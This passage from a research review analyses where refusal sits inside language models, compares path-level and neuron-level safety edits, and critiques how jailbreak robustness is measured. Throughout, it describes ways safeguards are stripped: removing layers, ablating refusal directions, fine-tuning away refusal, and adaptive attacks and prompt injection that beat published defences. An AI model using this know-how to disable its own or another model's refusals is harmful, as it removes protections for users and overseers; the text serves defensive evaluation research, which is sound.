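They pass only Δb to the next node on the path and continue until they reach the output. In the four-neuron example, removing the path from A through B lowers the harmful output from 3 to 1, just as cutting the link from A to B does. If B also fed the benign output, cutting the link would change both outputs, while removing the path would change only the harmful one.

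There are too many paths to score them all, so IPE searches backwards from the output and extends only partial paths whose effect exceeds a threshold. On GPT-2 Small, the version that swaps in a second prompt scored 2.24 on a benchmark, close to the 2.30 from patching edges one by one and well above the 0.25 from random selection. On Qwen-2.5, which has more layers, it scored 0.35, compared with 0.28 for random selection and 1.63 for a gradient method. Brunello and colleagues suspect that their search covered too few edges. The search also assumes that extending a path never increases its effect, which may be false if paths cancel each other out.

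Liu, Ganguli and colleagues (2026) observed paths cancelling each other out in *Revealing Pathway Interactions in Network Computations with Complete Path Contribution*. They score each path by multiplying the gradients along it and adding up the result as the input changes gradually from a baseline to its actual value. The scores of all paths sum exactly to the total change in the output. In a small network that recognises handwritten digits, they found a neuron that was very active on images of a 3 but added little to the score for "3", because strong positive and negative paths among its 16,384 paths to the output offset each other. Shortlisting neurons by their net effect would exclude this neuron, although cutting a few of its paths could change the output considerably. Their method can find the strongest of about 10²⁸ paths on a laptop, but they applied it to image networks and a model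 of the retina, not language models.

### Four ways to trace paths for safety

Safety studies work with models far larger than GPT-2 Small, and often with individual neurons. Llama-3-8B has 14,336 feed-forward neurons in each of its 32 layers, so there are about 100 billion possible links between neurons in different layers. None of the following four methods tests all of those links, let alone all the paths they form.

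TraceRouter sets a group of source neurons to zero and records which later neurons change. In the four-neuron example, setting A to zero would shift B and C by 2 each and leave D unchanged. The method would find B and miss D, and it would need a comparison with harmless prompts to exclude C. Its main strength is that the test is causal. But Shi and colleagues measure the effect of the sources on each later neuron, which does not by itself show that the later neurons affect one another. A neuron in layer 10 and another in layer 20 could both respond directly to the sources.

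A second approach works backwards from the output. *JPU* (Wang, Jian and colleagues, 2026) starts from the score of the word "Sure", which often opens answers to successful jailbreaks. It scores each feed-forward neuron by multiplying weight, activation and gradient, then subtracts the neuron's score on ordinary prompts. In the example, starting from the harmful output would give A and B a score of 2, D a score of 1 and C a score of 0. Subtracting the scores for the benign output would bring A down to 0 and leave B and D, which is the ideal cut. The approach can therefore find routes that tracing forwards from one source misses. However, it has the weaknesses of gradients, and it depends on "Sure" being a good stand-in for harmful answers in general. Each neuron's gradient also combines all routes from that neuron to the output, so the method scores neurons, not individual paths.

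*Who Bridges Safety?* (Miao, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) comes closest to testing individual links. The researchers study how refusal carries over between languages, starting with neurons that score highly on harmful prompts but not on ordinary ones. They then keep pairs in adjacent layers that pass either of two tests. In one, the two neurons must tend to fire together on harmful prompts, and more so than on harmless ones. In the other, the researchers replace the first neuron's activation with its average on harmless prompts and check whether the second neuron changes more than it does after the same edit to random neurons.

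Only the intervention test shows that one neuron influences another, since two neurons can also fire together because something earlier drives both. But co-activation selects most of the units. In Gemma-2-9B, co-activation on its own selected 3,923 units, the intervention test selected 108, and the two combined selected 3,971. The restriction to adjacent layers also leaves out links that skip layers.

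The fourth method, from *SafeEvo* (Yu, Huang and colleagues, 2026), learns an on/off switch for every feed-forward neuron instead of measuring influence between neurons. The switches are trained so that the model refuses harmful requests using only the neurons left on, complies with them using only the other neurons, and keeps the first group small. If we applied the first and last of these aims to the harmful output in the example, the switches would keep A, B and D, because B is useless without A. Turning off all three would also remove the benign output, so a set that is sufficient for a behaviour can include shared parts that a careful edit would leave on.

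Yu and colleagues call their result a subgraph rather than a set of isolated neurons because switching off a neuron in one matrix of a feed-forward block also removes an input to the block's last matrix. However, that is true of any set of neurons, and it concerns links within a block, not between layers. A better reason is that they train all the switches together, so whether one neuron stays on can depend on which others do. But separate runs on the same model found different circuits, each able to produce refusals on its own, with an average overlap of only 0.26, where 1 would mean identical sets.

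### Editing links or editing neurons

All four methods mostly produce a set of neurons spread over several layers, although their descriptions use the word "path" or "circuit". They then rescale those neurons, replace their activations or retrain their weights. TraceRouter rescales the selected neurons in each later layer, although Shi and colleagues write that it "physically severs" the path. In the example, this rescaling is like setting B to zero rather than cutting the link from A to B.

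The residual stream explains much of this, because changing a neuron's activation or outgoing weights changes the input to every later layer. Cutting the neuron's link to only one of those layers requires giving that layer its own version of the stream on every forward pass.

Li and colleagues did this in GPT-2 Small to reduce toxic text. They learned which edges to remove, and removed 12 of the 11,611. On the prompts that had led to the most toxic text, the average toxicity score fell from 0.94 to 0.57 on a scale from 0 to 1, while the model's error on ordinary text rose only from 4.26 to 4.28. Fine-tuning reduced toxicity to 0.01, but it damaged the model's predictions of ordinary text that followed a toxic passage much more than removing edges did. As in the four-neuron example, cutting links spared other behaviour but left some of the harm in place. However, the study used a small, old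 model and did not test jailbreaks.

When a path-level method and a neuron-level method covering many layers make the same edit, the best way to tell them apart is by how they choose neurons. A path-level method selects a neuron partly because of how it affects, or responds to, neurons in other layers. SN-Tune and NeST score each neuron without that information. By this standard, TraceRouter and the method of Miao and colleagues qualify most clearly. JPU fits less well, because its gradients pass through all later layers without isolating any one link. SafeEvo qualifies only if training the switches together counts as using influence between layers.

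Under this definition, a fair comparison should apply the same edit to the same number of neurons in the same layers and change only the rule that selects them. Shi and colleagues compared TraceRouter with a version that suppresses only the source neurons. TraceRouter did better, but it also edited more neurons in more layers, so the comparison cannot show that tracing caused the improvement.

Miao and colleagues ran a better test on Qwen3-8B. For every layer, they matched the neurons on their pathways with an equal number of other safety neurons that had similar importance scores and activation levels but no selected links. Replacing the pathway neurons' activations raised attack success by 61 percentage points on one set of harmful prompts and by 36 on another. Replacing the matched neurons' activations raised it by 9 points on the first set and by almost nothing on the second. This is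 the strongest evidence among these studies that information about other layers helps to identify neurons that matter. It does not show that the links themselves caused the difference, because both edits replaced whole neurons. Neurons that fire together with others may be more influential than other neurons with similar importance scores. Ruling that out would require cutting the links while leaving the neurons active.

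## Whether refusal sits in one place or is spread through the network

The case for path-level edits depends on the assumption that refusal involves several layers acting together. If one layer produced refusal almost entirely by itself, researchers could edit that layer and would gain little from tracing its connections. Studies have placed refusal in early, middle and late layers, sometimes within the same model. Some of them used too little data, but many of the conflicts arise because the studies measured different things.

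### The dispute over which layers matter

*Shaping the Safety Boundaries* (Gao, Geng et al., 2024) compared early findings on how jailbreaks work. In one study, researchers considered the low layers essential because jailbreak prompts already looked like harmless prompts there. Another group singled out the low and middle layers after converting the activations at each depth into words. A third singled out the deep layers, where the safety pattern they had extracted was strongest. These findings may be compatible, since a model could misclassify a prompt early on and the resulting difference could still be largest near the output.

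Studies also disagreed about whether jailbreaks move activations gradually or abruptly away from the region of harmful prompts. Studies on both sides used fewer than 100 prompts of each type. When Gao and colleagues raised the number from 60 to 500 in one of these analyses, the jailbreak activations, which had been close to the harmless ones, lay apart from both groups. The result of the study that favoured the low layers also changed with more prompts. With 100 prompts per type, a straight line separated harmful from harmless prompts, and most jailbreaks fell on the harmless side. With thousands of prompts, this separation disappeared and about half of the jailbreaks lay among the harmful prompts. A few dozen similar prompts can easily form neat groups that a larger, more varied set does not.

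An analysis of 32,507 prompts in Vicuna-7B, including seven types of jailbreak, found that jailbreaks shifted activations from the lowest layers onwards, most strongly in the low and middle layers. An automatic search for the best layers for constraining activations also selected mainly low and middle layers, such as layers 5 and 12 in Vicuna-7B and layers 2 and 12 in Llama 2, each of which has 32 layers.

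Other parts of the analysis are less convincing. Gao and colleagues moved the activations of harmful prompts in random directions and measured how far they had to move them before the model stopped refusing. The distance grew with depth, and they took this as a sign that early layers are easier to disrupt. But the activations' norm also grows with depth, so a shift of the same size is relatively smaller in a deep layer.

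They also concluded from two-dimensional plots that no straight boundary separates harmful from harmless prompts in most layers. The SafeInt classifiers, which used the full activations, separated such prompts accurately from about layer 10 onwards, even in a Vicuna model of the same size. Groups that overlap in a two-dimensional plot can still be separable in the full activations, which have thousands of dimensions.

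### Removing layers and silencing neurons

Zhao, Li and Sun (2025), in *SoK*, intervened at four levels in Llama 2 7B, Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B. They first replaced the tokens of successful jailbreak prompts with padding, one at a time. At least one replacement stopped the harmful answer for 70% to 76% of GCG prompts, but for only 28% to 36% of the more readable AutoDAN prompts. AutoDAN prompts thus rely more on their overall meaning than GCG prompts, which often depend on a single token.

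The other three interventions used 500 plainly harmful requests that the models normally refused:

- **Layers:** Removing a run of consecutive layers led to harmful answers for 91% to 93% of requests.
- **Neurons:** Silencing the neurons that best predicted harm did so for 47% to 58%. A neuron here is one coordinate of a layer's output.
- **Representations:** Shifting the activations at every layer towards the harmless average did so for 93% to 96%.

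Zhao and colleagues conclude that safety mechanisms are highly localised, in layers 2 to 12 and in 1–2% of neurons. The 1–2% figure follows largely from their method. They kept neurons with a z-score above 2.5 or below −2.5, and about 1.2% of values in any normal distribution fall outside that range, regardless of what the neurons do.

The evidence on layers is better, but the test was easy to pass, because a request counted as a success if removing any run of consecutive layers produced a harmful answer. In Llama 2, layer 2 was part of a successful run for about 76% of requests, while layers after 13 almost never were. The test also favours early layers, because removing one can disable a refusal mechanism in later layers.

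When the researchers limited the other two interventions to groups of seven layers in Llama 2, refusal looked less local:

| Layers edited | Harmful answers after silencing neurons | Harmful answers after shifting activations |
|---|---|---|
| All | 46.8% | 92.8% |
| 2–8 | 10.8% | 66.8% |
| 12–18 | 8.0% | 58.4% |
| 22–28 | 0.4% | 54.8% |

The three groups cover 21 of the 32 layers, yet their separate effects on neurons add up to only 19.2 points, below 46.8. Either the remaining layers matter a great deal or neurons in different groups can substitute for each other. Shifting activations worked more than half the time even in layers 22 to 28, although removing late layers had almost no effect. By that depth, the residual stream already contains the refusal signal, which shifting activations can overwrite but removing a layer leaves in place.

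### Why patching the last layer restores refusal

*When Safety Routing Breaks* provides the most striking evidence for a single location. Training Llama-3.1-8B on about 10,000 refusals reduced attack success to 0% on a set of harmful requests, but fine-tuning on 100 harmless examples then raised it to 59.6%. To find where the model had lost its refusals, the researchers used activation patching between the two versions on the same harmful prompts. At the position where the answer begins, they replaced the fine-tuned model's residual stream after one layer with the safety-trained model's.

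They measured the outcome by a margin m, which is the highest score of any refusal word minus the highest score of any compliance word:

share restored = (m after patching − m fine-tuned) / (m safety-trained − m fine-tuned)

Patching after the final layer restored 96.9% of the margin, more than patching after earlier layers did. The reverse patch, from the fine-tuned model into the safety-trained one, made the margin negative. The researchers conclude that the final layer's computation is the main cause of the change.

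The 96.9% alone cannot support that conclusion. Only the conversion into word scores follows the final layer, so a patch there brings in the combined result of all 32 layers. It would restore nearly the whole margin no matter which layers fine-tuning had changed.

For example, suppose a model has four layers that contribute separately to the margin, which is 4 before fine-tuning and 0 after it. The table shows how much of the margin each test would restore.

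| Where fine-tuning changed the model | Patch after layer 1 | Patch after layer 2 | Patch after layer 3 | Patch after layer 4 | Copy only layer 4's weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equally in all layers | 25% | 50% | 75% | 100% | 25% |
| Only in layer 4 | 0% | 0% | 0% | 100% | 100% |
| Only in layer 1 | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% | 0% |

Patching after layer 4 gives the same result in all three cases, so only the earlier patches can be used to distinguish them. In the real experiment, the share restored grew with depth and was by far the largest at the end, a pattern somewhere between the first two rows. The late layers seem to have contributed disproportionately.

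Even that is uncertain, because the patch replaced the residual stream at only one position. After an early patch, attention in later layers still copied information from the fine-tuned model's activations at the other prompt positions, which could have shifted the answer back towards compliance.

The researchers have separate evidence of a weak spot near the output. They measured how strongly a small change to the weights could alter the probability of a refusal. After fine-tuning, this sensitivity was 11.2 times as high in the output matrix of the last feed-forward block, but lower in the middle layers. In a comparison model trained to answer science questions, the sensitivity of correct answers in the same matrix rose only 1.2-fold. This makes the last layer a plausible place for refusal to break, but refusal could break there even if many earlier layers contribute to it.

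Other results in *When Safety Routing Breaks* suggest that much of the earlier computation survives. When the researchers converted the fine-tuned model's activations into word scores at each layer, the refusal score still rose through the middle and late layers, but the compliance score rose earlier and ended higher. Ten refusal examples were enough to bring attack success back to 0%. Starting the answer with an apology reduced it from 59.6% to 2.1%, but this is weaker evidence, because a model may continue a refusal simply when the answer opens with one.

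One layer can therefore have a large effect even when the computation runs through many. This also helps explain how a single-layer edit such as SafeInt can succeed, since the later layers still carry out the rest of the computation.

### Copying weights from a safer model

The last column of the example describes a different kind of experiment, in which researchers copy weights instead of activations. Zong, Mohanty and Krishnamachari (2026), in *Localizing Safety Alignment*, did this with two pairs of models, each consisting of a base model and a safety-trained model with the same architecture. They copied selected weights from the safety-trained model into the base model. They then tested the modified model only on prompts that the safety-trained model had refused and the original base model had answered, and counted how many it now refused.

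Their largest test used 100 harmful prompts and 100 harmless ones, selected in a similar way, on a 28-layer base model from DeepSeek.

| Weights copied | Harmful prompts refused | Harmless prompts refused |
|---|---|---|
| All feed-forward blocks | 61 | 33 |
| All attention blocks | 8 | 2 |
| First half of the layers | 24 | 4 |
| Second half of the layers | 44 | 7 |
| Last five layers | 8 | 0 |
| Feed-forward blocks of layers 8–11 | 13 | 1 |

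Copying the last five layers transferred few refusals. It should have transferred more if those layers computed refusal largely on their own. The contrast with the 96.9% from patching fits the convergence explanation, since copied late layers still get their input from the base model's earlier layers. The comparison is only suggestive, because the two studies used different models and measured different things.

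Zong and colleagues emphasise the gap between feed-forward and attention blocks, which also appeared in the other pair, a version of Llama-3.1-8B and its safety-trained counterpart. However, feed-forward blocks are much larger. In the DeepSeek model's architecture, they have roughly seven times as many weights as the attention blocks, and copying them transferred between seven and eight times as many refusals, so both kinds of block transferred about the same number of refusals per weight. A fair test would copy equal numbers of weights from each.

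To look for a location within the feed-forward blocks, the researchers divided them into groups of four layers and added the groups one at a time, always choosing the one that gained the most refusals. Layers 8 to 11 came first in all six searches, which covered both pairs and three sets of 30 harmful prompts. However, they led by only a single prompt in four searches and tied with other groups on refusals in the other two, where a secondary criterion decided. The consistency across searches is probably not just chance, but it shows a mild concentration at most. In the larger test, these layers, a seventh of the network, transferred about a fifth as many refusals as all the feed-forward blocks together.

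The Llama pair provides better evidence that refusal is spread through the network. On one set of 30 prompts, changing any single group of four layers transferred at most 2 refusals, but changing all the groups together transferred 21.

In five of the six searches, copying another group of layers at some point reduced the number of refusals. In the larger test, refusals rose from 13 out of 100 with one group to 64 with six, then fell to 61 with all seven. That last drop could easily be chance, especially as the models sampled their answers with some randomness. Still, the repeated drops suggest that the effect of copying a layer depends on which other layers are copied with it, which is hard to reconcile with a separate refusal module in one place.

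### How the training method changes the spread

Nguyen and colleagues asked whether where refusal sits depends on how a model learned to refuse. For each of the nine models they had safety-trained, they measured the length of the refusal direction at every layer and divided it by the average length of the activations there, because activations grow with depth. The table also includes attack success on WildJailbreak, a harder set of jailbreaks than the StrongREJECT prompts.

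| Model | Training | Where the refusal signal is strongest | Attack success, WildJailbreak | Over-refusal, XSTest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B (32 layers) | Supervised | Layers 22–27 | 47.8% | 59.6% |
| | Supervised with reasoning | Rises gradually | 45.3% | 42.8% |
| | ORPO | Layers 22–27 | 21.8% | 34.4% |
| Gemma-2-9B (42 layers) | Supervised | Layers 27–31 | 44.2% | 36.0% |
| | Supervised with reasoning | Layers 24–26 and 36–37 | 38.6% | 0.8% |
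| | ORPO | Late layers | 3.4% | 31.6% |
| Qwen3-8B (36 layers) | Supervised | Layers 22–30 | 35.3% | 62.4% |
| | Supervised with reasoning | Rises gradually | 36.6% | 24.0% |
| | ORPO | Layers 22–30 | 18.8% | 32.0% |

Training with written-out reasoning spread the signal across the layers in Llama and Qwen. It did not make them robust to WildJailbreak. They did about as well there as the supervised versions and much worse than the ORPO versions, whose signal had a clear peak. Reasoning helped more on StrongREJECT, reducing attack success from 31.0% to 7.9% in Gemma and from 7.4% to 4.3% in Qwen, while ORPO reached 0.0% in Gemma and 3.8% in Qwen. Over-refusal was lowest with reasoning in Gemma and Qwen, and with ORPO in Llama.

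A gradual rise in the signal also doesn't mean that many components contribute to refusal. Nguyen and colleagues patched whole layers and found that the effect on refusal peaked in the late layers for every training method, as expected if earlier paths converge there. When they patched single components in those layers, the results varied more. In the reasoning-trained Llama, a single feed-forward block in layer 31 had an effect of 0.90, where 1 would be the full difference between a harmful and a harmless prompt. In the supervised and ORPO versions of Gemma, the components they tested had similar effects, between 0.24 and 0.47.

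Refusal depended heavily on one block in the Llama version with the more gradual signal. In two Gemma versions with stronger peaks, it was spread more evenly, at least among the late components tested. Whether refusal counts as distributed therefore depends on whether one measures how peaked the signal is or how much refusal relies on individual components.

### Where an edit works best

Nguyen and colleagues also added the refusal direction at two sets of five layers, one with the strongest refusal signal and the other with the largest effect in patching. The table shows attack success on 250 WildJailbreak prompts before steering and at the highest strength they tried.

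| Model and training | Steering where the signal is strongest | Steering where patching has the largest effect |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma, supervised | 43.2% → 35.2% | 43.2% → 39.6% |
| Gemma, with reasoning | 36.0% → 17.2% | 38.0% → 32.8% |
| Qwen, supervised | 32.8% → 5.6% | 31.2% → 20.4% |
| Qwen, ORPO | 16.4% → 7.6% | 18.8% → 8.4% |

In three of the four cases, the layers with the largest patching effect were clearly the worse place to steer. This would make sense if these layers mostly carry the result of computation in earlier layers. Editing an earlier layer can affect all the later ones, although it can also do more damage. In the supervised Qwen model, steering at the layers with the largest patching effect cut accuracy on a sample of MMLU questions from 59.0% to 30.0%, while steering at the other layers left it unchanged. In the ORPO version, the layers with the largest patching effect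 were the better choice overall, because steering there reduced attack success by a similar amount without lowering accuracy.

These were single runs. Attack success differed by up to 2.4 points between two runs of the same model with no steering, so small differences in the table mean little.

Steering did not work in every model. It barely changed attack success in the reasoning-trained Qwen model. In Llama, steering at moderate strength reduced MMLU accuracy to 0% in two versions and 4% in the third. Guessing would give about 25%, so these versions had probably stopped producing usable answers.

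Editing one attention head was even less effective. In the supervised Gemma model, attack success stayed close to its starting value of 36%, and Nguyen and colleagues suspect that other components compensated for the edited head. In the ORPO version, they tried to reduce over-refusal by steering a head away from refusal, but over-refusal rose from 30.8% to 33.2%. Steering five whole layers in the same model lowered over-refusal from 31.6% to 20.4%, while attack success rose only from 3.2% to 4.0%. The head test in Llama is uninformative because the model repeated the question back even at strength zero, when the edit should have changed nothing.

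They call their results an alignment trilemma because none of their three training methods achieved all three goals: refusal that does not depend on a few components, steering towards safety that leaves other abilities intact, and behaviour that a small local edit can correct. Results from three methods do not prove that these goals conflict. The argument is also loose in places, since their main objection to reasoning-based training is the overhead of generating the reasoning, which is not one of the three goals.

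The first and third goals are in tension, though. If many components contribute about equally to refusal, changing one should do little, as in Gemma. SafeEvo's separate training runs found different circuits that could each produce refusals, which also suggests that changing one component would do little. This evidence supports editing several components at once more strongly than a large effect at a single layer supports editing only that layer. But the five-layer edit in Gemma also affected many components, and choosing them didn't require tracing a path.

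## How robustness is measured

A safety edit can withstand one kind of attacker and fail against another, so calling it robust means little without specifying the attacker. In *EvalSafetyGap*, a survey of 373 studies, Ulurmak and Kurban (2026) note that jailbreak success depends on the threat model (what the attacker can see and do), the number of attempts, the method of judging answers and the settings of the defence.

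### Four kinds of attacker

| Attacker | What the attacker can do | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed prompts | Send jailbreaks written without reference to the edited model | ROSI's tests on WildJailbreak |
| Optimised prompts | Revise prompts using the edited model's answers or gradients | SafeInt's tests with GCG and AutoDAN |
| Later fine-tuning | Train the edited model further | HARC's test with about 160 harmful examples |
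| Access to activations | Change activations while the model runs | Removing the refusal direction |

A good result in one row does not guarantee a good result in the next. HARC, for example, stopped most jailbreak prompts, but a short fine-tuning run removed that protection.

The rows can't simply be ranked by difficulty either. Someone who can change a model's activations usually has its weights and can try everything else in the table. But a test that only removes the refusal direction covers just one of those options, so a model that passes it could still fail on an ordinary jailbreak prompt.

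Which defences make sense also depends on the attacker. Steering protects a model only while the defender runs it, because someone with a copy can run it without the steering vector. A weight edit remains in the copy, although the attacker can try to reverse it.

### Counting successful attacks

Suppose a test sends n harmful requests. Write J(qᵢ, yᵢ) = 1 if a judge decides that answer yᵢ gives request qᵢ the harmful help it asks for, and 0 otherwise. The attack success rate (ASR) and defence success rate (DSR) are then

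ASR = (1/n) Σ J(qᵢ, yᵢ)

DSR = 1 − ASR

If 12 of 200 requests get a harmful answer, the attack success rate (ASR) is 6% and the defence success rate (DSR) is 94%. The two rates carry the same information but can give different impressions. Raising DSR from 96% to 98% halves the number of successful attacks, though it looks like a small gain.

Many attacks try several times and keep the best result. A common version of ASR therefore counts a request as a success if any of up to K answers is harmful. If each attempt succeeds independently with probability p, then

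P(at least one success) = 1 − (1 − p)ᴷ

If each attempt succeeds with probability p = 1%, 90 attempts produce at least one success about 60% of the time. The corresponding DSR is the share of requests on which every attempt fails, a much stricter standard than failure on a single attempt.

Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026), in *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*, tested Llama 2 on 50 harmful requests without a jailbreak. With one answer per request, the attack success rate (ASR) was 0%. With 100 answers per request at an ordinary sampling setting, it was 50% according to a language-model judge and about 42% according to an informal check by hand.

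The number of attempts can also change which attack looks stronger. Against Vicuna-7B, an attack that rewrites requests scored 64% and one that uses nested fiction scored 32%, but rewriting could generate up to 25 answers per request and nested fiction only one. When both could generate up to five, nested fiction scored 66% and rewriting 16%. This change also cut rewriting from five searches to one, so the number of answers may not explain the whole reversal.

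*HarmBench* (Mazeika, Phan and colleagues, 2024) found that the number of tokens a model generates could change the attack success rate (ASR) by up to 30% when the test only looked for refusal phrases. The benchmark fixed the length at 512 tokens.

### Why judges disagree

Reading thousands of answers by hand takes a lot of work, so researchers use automatic judges. Keyword matching searches an answer for phrases such as "I cannot" and counts the attack as a success if it finds none. A safety classifier is a model trained on labelled answers to recognise harmful ones. A language-model judge is a general-purpose model that receives the request, the answer and instructions for scoring.

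*Did the LLM Answer the Question?* (Davis, Emil-Popescu and Jana, 2026) gives two examples of harmless answers that judges wrongly counted as successful jailbreaks. A model asked for an advertisement encouraging children to eat laundry detergent warned parents about the danger instead. Keyword matching counted this as a success because the warning contained no standard refusal phrase. Another model, asked about mining cryptocurrency on hacked devices, explained how to investigate a breach of one's own wallet. A language-model judge counted that as a success, probably because the topic and tone matched.

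Scoring instructions can make such mistakes less likely. Souly, Lu and colleagues (2024), in *A StrongREJECT for Empty Jailbreaks*, ask the judge whether the model refused, and how specific and convincing its answer was:

score = (1 − refused) × (specific + convincing) / 2

The judge rates specificity and convincingness from 1 to 5, and the formula uses those ratings rescaled to run from 0 to 1. For example, a vague answer that does not refuse might get 2 for specificity and 3 for convincingness. These become 0.25 and 0.5, which average to a score of 0.375. With a threshold of 0.5, the attack has failed, but it would count as a success under keyword matching.

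Such differences accumulate. The table shows results for three attacks tested by Nguyen, Menon and colleagues, averaged over three models. Their language-model judge was a Qwen3 model that followed the StrongREJECT instructions.

| Attack | Keyword matching | Classifier | Language-model judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Translation into rarer languages | 96.0% | 62.7% | 2.7% |
| Nested fiction | 66.0% | 0.0% | 37.3% |
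| Persuasion | 62.0% | 6.7% | 52.7% |

The translation attack ranked first of eight under the first two judges and last under the third. In Vicuna, 31 of the 50 answers passed to the classifier only translated the request back into English. The classifier was the strictest judge for the other two attacks, so differences in strictness alone don't explain the disagreement. Some of it may come from the procedure, because different judges could score different answers when an attack produced several.

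Changing the judge model can matter just as much. Davis and colleagues kept the judging prompt fixed and found that ASR for an improved version of GCG ranged from 6% to 88% across three judge models. Each judge also took part in the attack it scored, so the answers being judged differed too. They propose a more cautious method, in which a model reads only the answer and infers what request it would satisfy, and later steps check whether this matches the real request. This method narrowed the range for the same attack to 12 percentage points but missed many real jailbreaks.

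Attack success is especially hard to judge when a model's internals have been edited, because a strong edit can make the model produce nonsense. Keyword matching counts nonsense as a successful attack because it contains no refusal, while a judge that looks for harmful help counts it as a successful defence. In one test by Davis and colleagues, a Qwen model whose weights had been edited to remove refusal had an attack success rate of 88% by keyword matching, 40% by the StrongREJECT instructions and 12% by a plain yes-or-no judge.

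The better judges agree fairly well with people. Souly and colleagues found that keyword matching overstated harm by 0.48 on average on a scale from 0 to 1, compared with about 0.01 for both their own judging instructions and the HarmBench classifier. *An Empirical Measurement of Jailbreaking Evaluators* (Mu, 2026) compared six judges on 400 answers that people had labelled. The HarmBench classifier agreed with the labels 88.3% of the time and StrongREJECT 89.5%. JADES, which splits a request into smaller questions and scores each one, reached 92.3%. The group that developed JADES also built that set of answers, but JADES came first on a second set from another group too.

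*A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) compared four judges with 6,642 human labels and reported accuracy close to chance, much lower than Mu's figures. However, people labelled only answers that another automatic judge had flagged as harmful. That leaves out the plain refusals that judges usually classify correctly, so the result describes difficult cases, and Mu's figures are a better guide to overall accuracy.

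The same study suggests correcting ASR by multiplying it by the judge's precision, the share of flagged answers that are harmful. If a judge gives an ASR of 40% and people confirm that half of a sample of flagged answers are harmful, the corrected ASR is 20%. This corrects for false alarms but not for harmful answers the judge missed.

False alarms matter most for strong defences. In Mu's main test, JADES wrongly flagged 5.8% of the harmless answers. If that rate held for a model with a true ASR of 1%, the measured ASR would be nearly 7%. The real error would probably be smaller, because a well-defended model gives many plain refusals, but it could still exceed the gap between two good defences.

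Attack success rates are safer to compare under a single judge than between papers. *Jailbreak susceptibility prediction and mitigation via the behavioral geometry of models* (2026) found that keyword matching gave higher rates than a language-model judge but ranked 79 models in much the same order (a rank correlation of 0.87). This gives some support to studies that compare several defences with one judge, but less if one of the edits changes how the model words its refusals.

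### Test sets

The harmful prompts in these studies come from a handful of collections:

- AdvBench has 520 harmful requests written by a language model. They are repetitive: Souly and colleagues counted 24 that ask for bomb-making instructions.
- HarmBench has 510 harmful behaviours, 400 in text and 110 with images. It reserves 100 for tuning and 410 for testing.
- StrongREJECT has 313 requests in six categories that major providers prohibit, chosen so that people can check the answers.
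- WildJailbreak, from *WildTeaming at Scale* (2024), has 262,000 prompts with responses. It contains direct requests and jailbreaks, along with harmless prompts that resemble each.
- MultiJail has harmful prompts in several languages, including some with little training data.

WildJailbreak was released mainly for safety training, so testing a defence on it gives weaker evidence of robustness if the defence was trained on prompts from the same collection.

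### Over-refusal and utility

A model that refuses everything has an attack success rate (ASR) of 0%, so a test of harmful prompts needs a matching test of harmless ones. *XSTest* (Röttger, Kirk and colleagues, 2023) contains 250 safe questions that sound unsafe, such as one about how to kill a Python process, and 200 unsafe questions with similar wording, such as one about killing a person. The unsafe questions are there to catch models that answer everything.

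Measuring over-refusal requires deciding whether partial refusals count. Röttger and colleagues found that Llama 2, with its original system prompt, fully refused 38% of the safe questions in their test and partly refused another 21.6%, often by objecting first and then answering. Its over-refusal rate is therefore either 38% or 59.6%. Röttger and colleagues had people label the answers, but many later studies match keywords, which may count a partial refusal as either a refusal or an answer.

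The figures are also imprecise because they are based on only 250 questions. For Llama-3.1-8B, Nguyen, Dras and Naseem report 95% intervals for over-refusal of 28.8% to 40.0% after ORPO and 36.8% to 48.8% after training with reasoning. The intervals overlap, so ORPO's advantage on this measure is uncertain.

Utility tests check whether the model can still do ordinary tasks. Yu and colleagues used three common ones: MMLU, which has multiple-choice questions on many subjects; GSM8K, which has grade-school mathematics problems; and HellaSwag, in which the model picks the most plausible continuation of a passage. Multiple-choice tests can miss damage to longer answers, which is a reason to add a test that scores written responses, such as MT-Bench.

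Small samples can hide losses here too. Nguyen, Dras and Naseem used 200 MMLU questions. With that many questions, a score of 60% has a margin of error of about 7 points either way, so an edit that lowered the score by 3 points could easily go unnoticed.

Researchers should measure attack success, over-refusal and utility at the same edit strength. Otherwise, a paper can report a method's safety at a high strength and its utility at a low one. To compare two methods, researchers can adjust their strengths until both refuse the same share of harmless prompts, then see which stops more attacks.

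### Attacks that adapt to the defence

A fixed test set measures a defence's average performance against existing prompts, but an attacker needs only one kind of prompt that works. Suppose a test contains 20 types of jailbreak in equal numbers, and a defence always blocks 19 of them but never blocks the remaining type. The attack success rate (ASR) is 5%, yet an attacker who discovers the remaining type can succeed every time.

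An adaptive evaluation tests for such weak spots. The attacker knows how the defence works, optimises against the edited model and has enough time and computing power to search properly. Prompts optimised against the original model and replayed against the edited one are fixed prompts, however strong the method that produced them. SafeInt's tests fall between fixed-prompt and adaptive evaluation, because they ran standard optimisers against the edited model.

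*The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and Sitawarin, 2025), the strongest recent evaluation, found that adaptive attacks bypassed 12 published defences, most of them more than 90% of the time. The original papers had reported attack success rates near zero for the majority of these defences.

Similar evidence comes from prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in material the model reads while working for someone else. *Defending against Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks via Reasoning-enabled Task Alignment* (2026) recorded the highest ASR against each defence for fixed and for adaptive attacks. The average of these rates rose from 21.7% with fixed attacks to 41.8% with adaptive ones on Qwen3-4B, and by 11.5 points on Llama-3.1-8B. The adaptive attacks ran on a subset of 40 vulnerable cases, which may have widened the gap. Still, some of the defences that did best against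 fixed attacks were among those with ASRs of up to 50% against adaptive ones.

A successful adaptive attack proves that the defence has a weakness, while a failed one shows only that the search did not find one. A failed attack is stronger evidence of robustness when more effort went into it. A serious attack on a path-level edit would include looking for harmful answers that do not depend on the edited path.

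### Controls for a claim about paths

Strong results against adaptive attacks would show that a path-level edit works, but not that it works because of path tracing. To establish that, researchers need to compare the edit with others that differ only in how the components were chosen.

| Control | Explanation it tests |
|---|---|
| The same edit on an equal number of random neurons | Any edit of this size would have helped |
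| The same edit on neurons selected without information about other layers | Scoring each neuron separately would have been enough |
| Equal numbers of edited neurons and layers | One edit simply covered more of the network |
| Equal edit strength | One edit simply changed the activations more |
| Several random seeds | One run was lucky |

The random control is the most common and the easiest to pass. Yu and colleagues removed the refusal circuit from a pre-trained Llama-3-8B, and ASR on HarmBench rose from 48.4% to 91.2%. Removing the same number of random neurons had a much smaller effect, which shows that the selected neurons matter for refusal. Neurons scored one at a time might also have passed this test, as SN-Tune's did when its developers switched them off.

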